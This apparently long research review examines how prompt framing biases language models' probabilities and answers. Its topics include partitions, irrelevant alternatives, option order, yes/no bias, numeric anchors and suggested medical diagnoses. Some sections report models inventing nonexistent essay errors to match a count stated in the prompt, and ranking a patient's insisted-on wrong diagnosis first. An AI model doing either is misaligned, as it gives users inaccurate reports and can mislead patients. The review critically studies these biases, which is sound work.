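GPT-5.1 can give fairly consistent probabilities for a claim and its negation, but give probabilities that are far from coherent when the same possibilities are divided more finely.

Squared errors don't show whether the totals were too high or too low, but another of the paper's tests makes it possible to work this out. Yuan and colleagues multiplied every forecast by the same factor c, and the partition error fell from 0.224 to 0.179. Violations between nested events shrink in exact proportion to c, and they fell by 4.9%, so c was about 0.951. If E₁ is the error before the multiplication and E₂ the error after it, then

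average T = (1 − c² + c²E₁ − E₂) / (2c(1 − c)).

The probabilities should total 100%, but the average total was about 128% for partitions and 103% for negation pairs. Some negation totals were too high and others too low, so their errors nearly cancelled out.

Random variation between runs explains much of the negation error but little of the partition error. Averaging ten independent runs should remove 90% of a purely random error, but it removed 76% of the negation error and 21% of the partition error. With unlimited runs, the typical miss would still be about 8 points for negation pairs and 41 points for partitions.

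Redelmeier and colleagues found the same pattern in physicians and medical students, with totals near 100% for two outcomes and well above 100% for three or more. Like Jev's totals, this pattern is evidence against a single shared bias factor. It doesn't show that the wording caused the excess, because GPT-5.1 ran a separate search for each question. If news about each candidate tends to make that candidate look strong, the total would exceed 100% even if the model ignored the wording. Separating the effects of wording and search would require giving the model the same articles for every question.

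### When the prompt lists the alternatives

Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities. They asked it about three exclusive labels both one at a time and in a single question that listed all three, using the same passage and definitions. With the list, the probabilities had to add up to 100%, so the average for a label fell from 38% to 33%. Individual probabilities changed by nine percentage points on average, some up and some down.

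Listing the alternatives fixes the total of their probabilities, but the odds between them can still be wrong. In the election example, suppose the list contains only Ruiz and Okafor, and somebody adds a fringe candidate with no real chance. Ruiz's and Okafor's probabilities should barely fall, and the ratio between them should stay the same. Choice theorists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

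Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested how adding an option affects the choices of Jev, a hosted decision model. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made almost 300,000 calls. The task was classifying texts, mostly customers' requests, rather than forecasting. For each text, they asked Jev to choose between the correct label and its strongest rival, then added a third option and measured how much the odds between the first two changed.

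Every time, the odds moved by more than run-to-run variation could explain. An unrelated news topic typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23, although it received at most 0.1% of the probability. Options similar to one of the original labels shifted them by 0.24 to 0.32, and a paraphrase of the wrong label shifted them by 0.43 to 0.52. A shift of 0.3 turns a probability of 70% into about 63% or 76%. The measured shifts come from the roughly one quarter of texts where both labels had a real chance. Across all the banking requests, adding an option that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice only 5% to 6% of the time.

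The direction of the shift was partly predictable. An option that resembled the wrong label took probability mainly from that label, which helped the correct one. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's probability only from 66% to 64%. If Jev had treated the paraphrase as a separate option, as likely as the original, the correct label would have dropped to about 49%.

Longer lists caused larger distortions. When unrelated labels were added as padding, the typical shift grew from 0.26 with four options to 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255. With 255 options, the odds tended to move against the correct label, and accuracy over all texts fell from 85% to 81%.

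Rajput and colleagues also tested an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with all the options in the prompt. Adding a single option shifted its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10, far more than it shifted Jev's. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is small and lacks the usual training to follow instructions, so the size of the shift may be different in a frontier model.

Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the dependence on the list, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. Comparing options side by side evidently helped it find the best one. Forecasters therefore have a reason to list the candidates if they only need the likely winner, and to ask about Ruiz alone if they want to track Ruiz's chances as other candidates enter and leave the race.

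Putting several separate questions in one prompt is not a safe compromise for every model. It made no measurable difference to Jev, even with 128 unrelated questions in the same call. But *Judged in Company* (2026) found that regrouping the items in a batch changed 11% to 22% of the decisions made by five language models when they judged harmfulness or graded answers. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items' keys changed at most 8.4%. The models gave verdicts rather than probabilities, so the size of any change in probability is unknown.

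### Labels and positions

Even when a list contains the right options, their names and order can affect the probabilities a model assigns. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues gave ten open-weight models, chosen to reflect the state of the art in late 2025, a choice between outcomes labeled with letters and stated that all were equally likely. They then had the models complete a sentence reporting the outcome and recorded the probability each assigned to the token "A".

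| Number of outcomes | Correct probability of "A" | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 72% to 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% to 91% |
| 6 | 17% | 24% to 79% |

The letter A is also the first option, so this test alone can't distinguish a preference for the label from a preference for the position. In other versions that reversed the order, models generally favoured whichever outcome came first, but Mistral Small 24B preferred "Left" to "Right" in either order. With "Heads" and "Tails", it favoured whichever came first. Mentioning an earlier roll of a fair die also distorted predictions for the next roll, with some models favouring the number mentioned and others avoiding it.

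The same models usually answered correctly when a multiple-choice question asked for the probability. Mondal and colleagues therefore measured which word a model tends to write next, which can differ sharply from the percentage it would report. Their results are a reason to vary the order of the options when a model forecasts in percentages, but they don't show how large the error in those percentages would be.

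### A bias toward "no"

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the well-documented tendency of people to say "yes" too often in surveys, and concluded that models have a bias toward "no". The opposite bias might be expected if naming a possibility makes it seem more likely.

Braun gave five models passages from legal texts and asked for one-word answers. In one version, the model chose between two labels. In others, the question named only the first label, asking for instance whether a sentence was a definition, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether it disagreed. In English, models rejected the first label between 31% and 203% more often when asked the plain yes-or-no question than when choosing between the two labels. GPT-4o, for example, chose the first label 63% of the time when given both but said "yes" to it only 37% of the time. The German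 and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

When the question asked whether the models disagreed with the first label, so that "no" meant accepting it, all five answered "no" less often than they chose that label from the list. Braun reports that "no" became more common in four of the five, but this compares "no" with how often the models chose the second label, which is the wrong comparison because "no" here means the first.

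The English counts allow a more direct test. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its "yes" rates for the two questions should add up to 100%. The totals below come from the unrounded counts.

| Model | "Yes", agree | "Yes", disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
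| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

On this test, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o is close to neutral. These results contradict the claim that models prefer "no" regardless of what that answer implies.

In Braun's experiment, the models accepted a label less often when the question named it alone than when they chose it from a list. If naming a label inflated its probability, the opposite should have happened. But the label always came first in the list, which may have made the models choose it more often. Mondal and colleagues found a preference for the first option in two of the models Braun tested, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. The task also had only two possible answers, and support theory predicts no inflation in that case. In addition, one-word answers don't show how far a probability moved. The experiment is evidence against the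 broad idea that models agree with whatever a question names, but it has little bearing on forecasts where several rival hypotheses go unnamed.

More recent models also differ in whether they are more accurate on questions whose correct answer is "yes" or "no". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". They turned written reasoning off or to its lowest setting wherever the model allowed it. Fifteen models were more accurate when the correct answer was "yes", and fourteen when it was "no".

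Part of the apparent preference for "yes" or "no" came from negated questions. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned toward "no" across all questions, but on questions without negation, which include most forecasting questions, it was right 89% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 87% when it was "no". On those same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward "yes" (right 99% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 65% when it was "no"), and GPT-5.4-mini leaned toward "no" (67% and 89%).

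Opus 4.7 said "yes" to 10% of questions that asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", but to 66% of those that asked whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". A question like "Is it not correct that...?" can invite agreement, so some of the "yes" answers may reflect a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. Testing a forecaster with negated questions raises the same problem, since the word "not" could be why the probabilities given for an event and its negation add up to more than 100%.

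Wording can also imply that a possibility is true rather than just name it. *FramingQA* (2026) tests this in law, medicine, finance and robotics. It keeps the facts the same but slants the question, adds a slanted premise before a neutral question, or does both. Across nine open models, even those with high accuracy on each version separately sometimes gave different answers to different versions of the same question.

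## Numbers in the prompt as anchors

A prompt can also include a number with the hypothesis, as when a doctor asks whether the chance of lupus is above or below 90%. Numbers like this shift people's estimates even when they come from a wheel of fortune. Researchers have tested this effect on language models many times, but nearly always by asking for quantities, such as the number of fjords in Norway, rather than probabilities. The results show how strongly a number in the prompt can shift an answer, but they apply to the probability of a hypothesis only by analogy.

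### Measuring the pull

Most experiments on models copy the two steps of the wheel of fortune experiment. The model first answers a comparison question, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then gives an estimate. Careful experiments also include a version of the prompt with no number. A shorter variant skips the comparison and opens with an unrelated statement, such as that a slot machine stopped on 114.

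Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, compared a prompt that contained a number with one that didn't. The model plays a manager deciding what share of a budget to spend on, for example, promoting a new service. One prompt asks only for the share, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. The question has no right answer, and a model could reasonably take the mention of 87% as a hint about the company's plans.

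Factual questions avoid the first problem. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, sets the anchors by multiplying and dividing the true value by 1.5, and computes the anchoring index on a log scale:

index = (ln high estimate − ln low estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor).

Here the high estimate is the one the model gives after the high anchor. If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 66.7. Suppose the model answers 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one. The numerator is ln(110/95), or 0.147, and the denominator is ln(150/66.7), or 0.811, so the index is about 0.18.

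The ordinary index is also 0.18 in this case, because the anchors are fairly close together. The two versions differ when the anchors are orders of magnitude apart. With anchors of 10 and 1,000 and estimates of 50 and 200, the ordinary index is 0.15 and the log index is 0.30. Logarithms suit quantities such as populations, where estimating half the true value is about as bad as estimating double.

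The version with no number shows how far each anchor moved the answer. If the model answers 100 without an anchor, the high anchor moved it 24% of the way to 150 and the low anchor moved it 13% of the way to 66.7, both on the log scale. The index is the average of the two. It doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that answered 220 and 190 would also score 0.18. A low index also doesn't prove that a model resists anchors in general, because, as Jhang notes, a model that knows the exact answer has good reason to ignore both numbers.

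### GPT-4 and a forecasting game

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran one of the first large tests of anchoring in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They used 62 questions from a forecasting game, such as predicting Tesla's share price next Tuesday or the temperature at a beer festival in Ottawa. Each prompt gave one background hint, usually a relevant fact such as last week's value, followed by a low or high number. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions.

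That average combines very different results for two kinds of number. In 42 questions the numbers were facts, such as the lowest and highest share price on one day the week before. The question-by-question results imply that the median movement in answers across these questions was 21% of the distance between the numbers for GPT-4 and 13% for GPT-4o. In another 12 questions the numbers were predictions that the prompt attributed to someone from the game, and the median movement was 92% for GPT-4 and 95% for GPT-4o. A forecaster who knows little else has some reason to follow a prediction from someone who may know more, so the 0.45 mixes anchoring with sensible use of evidence. Instructions to ignore the prediction or to reason step by step did not reliably reduce its effect.

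Across these 54 questions and three models, the answers moved away from the anchor in only 11 cases, and 9 of those came from GPT-3.5. Its answers also varied far more from run to run. Lou and Sun concluded that anchors affect the stronger models more consistently, but that variation could also have hidden a similar effect in GPT-3.5.

### Weaker, stronger and reasoning models

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie et al., 2025) compared 11 models on SynAnchors, a dataset with 60 questions in the two-step format and 40 that open with an irrelevant number. A language model drafted the questions, and human reviewers kept those that common models were unlikely to answer correctly.

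Huang and colleagues normally ran each version of a question 100 times. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. For an irrelevant number, the difference had to be significant and the answer had to change by more than 20% on average. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Average index, two-step | Anchored, two-step | Anchored, irrelevant number |
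|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |

Stronger models tended to be less anchored, especially by irrelevant numbers. The two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did best overall, but only slightly better than GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues didn't test either with its reasoning switched off, so differences in size or training could explain that lead. When they prompted two smaller models to reason before answering, the overall share of anchored questions fell in only one of them. Qwen3 also had only 30 runs per question, which made significant differences harder to detect.

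The scoring probably exaggerates anchoring in the smallest models. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index, so a question could count as anchored even if the answer moved away from the anchor. Their measure for irrelevant numbers also ignores direction, and it includes ordinary variation between runs. Unstable answers therefore make a model look more anchored here, whereas they may have had the opposite effect for GPT-3.5 in Lou and Sun's test.

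An average index is also ambiguous. A model scores 0.4 whether it moves 40% of the way to the anchor on every question or copies the anchor on 40% of the questions and ignores it on the rest.

### Familiar facts and invented quantities

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found both extremes in one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Some questions asked about general-knowledge quantities, and others with the same structure asked about commodities Bose had invented, so the model could not have learned those answers in training.

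Bose also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message). In half the conditions, it described the task as part of a study on anchoring bias, and in the other half as routine estimation. The table gives the median anchoring index.

| | Routine estimation task | Prompt names anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 |

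On familiar facts, the model gave the answer it had learned regardless of the anchor, but on invented quantities it essentially returned the anchor. Bose repeated the experiment with a sentence describing the model as either agreeable or skeptical. The median for familiar facts stayed at 0.000, and the medians for invented quantities ranged from 0.90 to 1.01.

Naming the bias did not reduce it, and the index rose slightly, even though naming an experiment can change this model's behaviour. In Bose's adaptation of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer, the model followed the group 0% of the time when the prompt didn't name the experiment and 83% of the time when it did.

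An index near 1 looks like an extreme bias, but the anchor was the only information the prompt gave about the quantity. Bose gives equal weight to the possibility that repeating it was rational. A standard formula for combining two uncertain sources shows why:

estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here σ is the uncertainty in the model's own estimate and τ is the uncertainty in the anchor as a guide to the truth, both as standard deviations. The weight w is the ordinary anchoring index. It is 0 for a known fact, where σ is 0, and close to 1 for an invented quantity, where σ is very large. If the two sources are equally uncertain, w is 0.5, close to the 0.49 or so that Bose cites for people. The formula doesn't justify following a number known to be random, because τ is then infinite and w should be 0 however little the model knows.

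Bose concludes that the model lacks the partial reliance on anchors that people show. But partial reliance should appear on questions the model is partly informed about, and the experiment included none that were known to be of that kind. The median also hides some variation. The model's answers could have shifted on a minority of the familiar questions and still produced a median of zero, and on 3% to 4% of the invented ones the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher. Each condition had at most a dozen questions, repeated 20 times, and Bose ran the anchoring test on only one model.

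### Certainty or accuracy

The model in Bose's experiment was presumably both right and confident about the familiar facts, so either correctness or confidence could explain its resistance. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) separates the two in six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Owusu and Feldman asked 50 factual questions, such as how old Gandhi was when he died, and opened the prompt with a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on 64 or 79.

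They recorded the token probabilities of nine candidate answers, with and without the anchor. They defined certainty as the probability of the most likely answer without the anchor. They measured the anchor's effect as total variation distance, the share of probability that moves from some answers to others.

When the model's certainty was one standard deviation higher, the anchor moved its probability by about 0.04 less. Once Owusu and Feldman accounted for certainty, accuracy made no detectable difference. A model sure of a wrong answer shifted about as little as one sure of the right answer. Both findings held when they expanded the set to 99 questions.

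Part of the link with certainty could be arithmetic, because the same change in a model's scores moves less probability when the model starts out sure. Lowering the log-odds of the favourite answer by 1 takes it from 50% to 27%, but only from 95% to 87%. The candidate answers also limited the test of accuracy. For Gandhi's age they all lay between 64 and 79, so even a model that knew nothing could miss the true value of 78 by at most 14 years.

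When Owusu and Feldman pooled data across models, the link between certainty and resistance was stronger in post-trained models, which have been further trained to turn a text predictor into an assistant, than in base models. Each base model also showed the link on its own, though it was weak in Qwen. Pooling weakened the link because the two base models expressed certainty on different scales.

High anchors had larger effects than low ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, low anchors moved the average estimate toward the anchor on exactly half of the questions, the rate expected by chance. The distance measure for that model therefore partly reflects instability rather than anchoring.

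### When the prompt states the number as a fact

Newer models can still follow a number almost completely if the prompt presents it as true. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages from student essays. Some prompts overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and others understated it by two.

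Changing the number stated in the prompt by four changed the reported number by 3.3 to 3.7 in GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. In Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reported number changed by at most 0.2, an index of about 0.05 or less.

With no number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported about 12 errors in passages that had 5 on average. When told there were two more errors than the true count, it reported exactly the stated number every time. GPT-4o sometimes invented errors to reach the stated number. In a passage with four real errors, it found one of them when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported the same one and added five false ones.

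These prompts effectively tell the model to find a given number of errors, and Yang acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish anchoring from following instructions. Both Gemini models reported too few errors regardless of the prompt, so Gemini's low index may reflect a strong tendency to report few errors rather than better judgment.

### Which part of the prompt carries the shift

*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) looked at how an anchor changes the probability of every possible answer. It tested six small, older models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on variants of the question about African countries in the United Nations. The anchors in each pair were 55 points apart.

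For each prompt, Valencia-Clavijo computed the log-probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, and took the average answer. The high anchor raised that average in 58 of 60 comparisons. The typical shift was about half the distance between the anchors in Gemma-2B but only a tenth in Phi-2. Llama-2-7B was erratic, with shifts from −6 to +53 points. The overall results leave out the original African question because models may have read about the experiment in training. On that question, Llama-2-7B's average answer rose from 0.1% with the low anchor to 63% with the high anchor.

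To measure how much the number contributes, Valencia-Clavijo used the Banzhaf value, a measure originally devised for voting power. The prompt has four fields: an opening scene, a comparison question, a request for an estimate and the number itself. The other three fields can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination S, the method compares the log-probability of answer i with and without the number, and then averages the eight differences:

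β(i) = (1/8) Σ [log P(i | S and the number) − log P(i | S)].

Averaging β, the number's contribution, over all 101 answers gives one figure each for the high and low anchors. On a question about South American countries, Gemma-2B's average answer rose from 23% to 52%, and the number's contribution was 2.45 larger for the high anchor. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the answer on all ten questions, but its contribution was smaller than the low anchor's on eight of them.

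Valencia-Clavijo takes this mismatch as a sign that the two measures capture different aspects of a model's sensitivity. A simpler explanation is that the contribution is averaged across answers. If a high anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of the high answers and subtracts 1 from that of the same number of low answers, the estimate rises but the average contribution doesn't change. If the anchor adds 1 to the log-probability of every answer, perhaps because the model becomes more likely to reply with a percentage at all, the average contribution rises and the estimate stays the same. The average is therefore weak evidence of whether the anchor raises or lowers the estimate.

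Only the number differs between the high-anchor and low-anchor prompts, so comparing them already shows that the number causes the shift. The Banzhaf value adds a measure of how much the number affects the answers' probabilities when parts of the prompt are missing. The results cover only the number's contribution, so they can't show whether it matters more than the comparison question. They also don't show how the model produces the shift internally.

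### Pathways inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Researchers find out which parts matter for a behaviour by running the model on two prompts and copying internal values, called activations, from one run into the other.

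Huang and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ten questions from their anchoring tests. Activations at the anchoring hint's words mattered only before the middle layers, and they generally mattered no more than activations at the question's subject. They concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect that arises early in processing.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced the connections between components in four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice items with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. One prompt began by describing a slot machine that stopped on the anchor. Its control replaced the number with a string of X's with the same number of tokens.

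The anchors moved the estimates in the expected direction in all four models. The average shifts correspond to an index of roughly 0.34 for the tuned Qwen model, 0.25 for its base version and less than 0.1 for the two Llama models.

To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number that the anchor changes. They used m, the model's raw score for the correct option minus its raw score for the anchor option. A lower m means that the anchor option has become more competitive. The procedure then has four steps:

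1. Run the control prompt and the anchored prompt, and record the activations.
2. Score every connection by how much its activation changes between the two runs and how strongly that change affects m.
3. Keep the highest-scoring connections at their control values and give all the others their values from the anchored run.
4. Calculate how much of the original difference in m this recovers: (m with these connections kept − m with none kept) / (m in the control run − m with none kept).

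A result of 1 means that the selected connections, called a circuit, fully restore the unanchored preference. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best method for selecting connections recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the difference. The corresponding method for selecting whole components recovered 0.60 to 0.71, and random connections recovered 0.25 to 0.33. Selecting connections has a built-in advantage because each component has many connections, and the method can keep some and discard others.

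Circuits that Owusu and colleagues found with low anchors worked almost as well on high anchors, and vice versa, with average recovery between 0.93 and 0.98. In each model, about two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors.

Circuits transferred less reliably between base and tuned models. Average recovery was still at least 90%, but small circuits sometimes failed. With 5% of the connections and low anchors, the base Qwen model's own circuit recovered 92% of the difference in that model, while the tuned model's circuit recovered only 29%. In the tuned Llama model, its own circuit recovered 41% and the base model's circuit recovered 17%.

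Small circuits didn't always transfer well between low and high anchors. In the tuned Qwen model, the low-anchor circuit recovered 46% of the difference for high anchors, while the high-anchor circuit recovered 174% for low anchors. The averages cap recovery at 100%, so they don't reflect such overshoots.

The connections that mattered were in Llama's early layers but in Qwen's middle and late layers. Huang and colleagues' result for a Llama model fits this pattern, but their conclusion that anchoring is shallow doesn't extend to Qwen.

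Because the method changes activations and observes the result, it supports the causal claim that restoring these connections is enough to restore most of the model's preference for the correct option over the anchor. It doesn't show what the connections compute. The anchor is one of the options, so the connections might just match a number in the prompt to the same number in the list, without affecting nearby values. In the tuned Llama model, changes in m were also only weakly related to how far high anchors moved the estimate (rank correlation 0.18).

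The number of answer options also affects anchoring. With only two options, high anchors moved the tuned Qwen model's estimate away from the anchor by 42% of the range. The high and low anchors both shifted estimates in the expected direction on 2% of the questions with two options, compared with 66% with nine.

### From quantities to probabilities

None of these researchers asks a model for the probability of a hypothesis. Lou and Sun, Huang and colleagues, Bose, and Jhang ask for quantities, Yang asks for counts, and Malberg and colleagues ask for shares of a budget. Valencia-Clavijo asks for a percentage, but it is the percentage of UN members that are in Asia, which is a fact rather than a degree of belief. The two studies led by Owusu measure token probabilities, but only to find out which quantity the model is more likely to give.

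A model has rarely memorised the chance that a particular patient has lupus, so an index of zero on familiar facts is weak evidence that its estimate will resist an anchor. The symptoms in the prompt do give the model some evidence, which places the case between familiar facts and invented quantities, a range where Bose has no data.

A test with probabilities would also need a different scale, such as log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. Multiplying a true probability of 80% by 1.5 gives an impossible anchor of 120%. The choice of scale can change the size of the result considerably. For the Iowa physicians who estimated the chance of a pulmonary embolism after seeing anchors of 1% and 90%, the index is 0.34 in percentage points but about 0.20 in log-odds.

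## Suggested diagnoses in medical cases

A description of a patient often includes someone's guess at the diagnosis. The patient may write "I think I have lupus", or a referral letter may name the disease the doctor suspects. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* also lists triage labels and preliminary test results among the early information that sways physicians. A prompt can suggest a diagnosis indirectly, by describing an earlier patient with similar symptoms or opening with the findings that point to one disease. In a longer consultation, the model itself can introduce the guess by settling on a diagnosis early and then asking only about that.

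In interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, several clinicians said their follow-up questions could lead AMIE, Google's diagnostic model, to conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Physicians who reviewed answers for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a user assumed a diagnosis such as lymphoma, the model responded to that possibility without first asking about other symptoms.

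Researchers have measured the effect many times, though nearly always as a change in the final diagnosis and not in its probability.

### One sentence added to an exam question

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and added one sentence to each in support of a wrong option. They called the result BiasMedQA. For an invented patient with lupus, the two prompts might look like this:

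- Without the sentence: "A 29-year-old woman has aching joints, tiredness and a rash across the cheeks. What is the most likely diagnosis? A: Lupus. B: Viral infection. C: Rosacea. D: Drug reaction."
- With the sentence: the same text, plus "Most of your colleagues believe that C: Rosacea is the correct answer."

Schmidgall and colleagues call this a false-consensus cue. They wrote six others:

- frequency: doctors most often diagnose such cases as X
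- confirmation: "you", the model, are initially confident that the answer is X
- recency: you recently diagnosed a similar patient with X
- self-diagnosis: the patient is convinced that medical sources point to X
- status quo: your hospital has been using X for ten years
- cultural: people from the patient's culture often treat X with herbal remedies

The wrong option appears in the list of answers either way, so the comparison measures the effect of also giving a reason to favour it, rather than the effect of naming it alone. Some of the sentences that give this reason fit their questions badly. For example, one describes a hospital "using" rosacea, a skin condition, for ten years. Not every question is about a diagnosis; one is about what a trainee surgeon should do after accidentally cutting a tendon.

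*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test on newer models. The table shows each model's accuracy without a cue and how many percentage points that accuracy drops with a cue. The first six models are from the original test and the last six are from the repeat.

| Model | No cue | Average loss, seven cues | Confirmation | Frequency | False consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
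| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 5.4 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.8% | 7.8 | 2.1 | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7% | 18.6 | 9.0 | 22.3 | 25.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 42.9% | 18.6 | 11.1 | 26.2 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.7% | 20.0 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 21.8 |
| PMC Llama 13B | 33.4% | 10.0 | 8.4 | 11.0 | 17.9 |
| o4-mini | 92.5% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.5% | 6.1 | 3.1 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.3% | 4.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
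| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 77.5% | 14.4 | 10.5 | 25.1 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 5.5 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 3.2 |

GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when the model was told that it was already confident in the wrong answer, but fell ten percentage points when it was told that its colleagues believed that answer. Schmidgall et al. report these losses as 0.2% and 14.0%, which exaggerates the contrast because the first figure is in percentage points and the second is a share of GPT-4's original accuracy. They also call false consensus, the cue about colleagues, by far the most damaging, with an average loss of 24.9%. But the accuracies in their table give an average loss of 17.7 points, slightly less than the 18.2 points for the frequency cue.

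Most of the weaker models in the original test lost more accuracy. With the frequency cue, Llama 2 answered 10.4% of the questions correctly. Random guessing among four or five options would get 20% to 25% right, so the cue must have drawn the model toward the wrong option rather than just making its answers more random.

In the repeat, a model's accuracy without a cue did not reliably predict how well it resisted cues. DeepSeek V3 was far more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B without a cue, but its average loss was more than twice as large. The most persuasive cue also varied by model. False consensus hurt GPT-4 most and o4-mini least. o4-mini was the only model in the repeat designed to reason at length before answering, which may explain its resistance, but it also had the highest accuracy without a cue.

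### A patient who believes the wrong diagnosis

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, turned the same 1,273 exam questions into conversations, which are closer to how real patients usually express beliefs than a single sentence at the end of a question. GPT-4o mini played the patient, and the model under test talked to it for three rounds before choosing from four options. In the ordinary version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the biased version, the patient believed in the most plausible wrong option, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest. Zuo and colleagues ran each version three times.

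| Model | Ordinary consultation | Biased consultation | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |

When the models instead got the whole case in a single prompt, their accuracy was within six points of their accuracy in the ordinary consultations, so the conversation alone did not lower accuracy much.

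These losses are mostly larger than those in BiasMedQA, but they measure more than the effect of mentioning a diagnosis, because the biased patient also presents the evidence differently. The biased consultations still usually contained the necessary information. When Zuo and colleagues gave the transcripts to o1-mini, a reasoning model, it was 10 to 39 points more accurate than most of the models that had conducted the consultations.

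Zuo and colleagues also report that for every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief, which they take as a sign of systematic conformity. The fall in accuracy is much better evidence, because with only three wrong options, a third of the errors would match by chance. The most plausible wrong option should account for more than a third, even with an unbiased patient.

All six models are old. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models in two widely used chat assistants. In each conversation, a model read one of 1,391 cases and listed the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any medical information, and the model updated its list after each turn.

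On average, the models moved the diagnosis the patient suggested to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one. Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% of the close cases and Luna in 15.7%. Most of the changes came after the patient's first objection.

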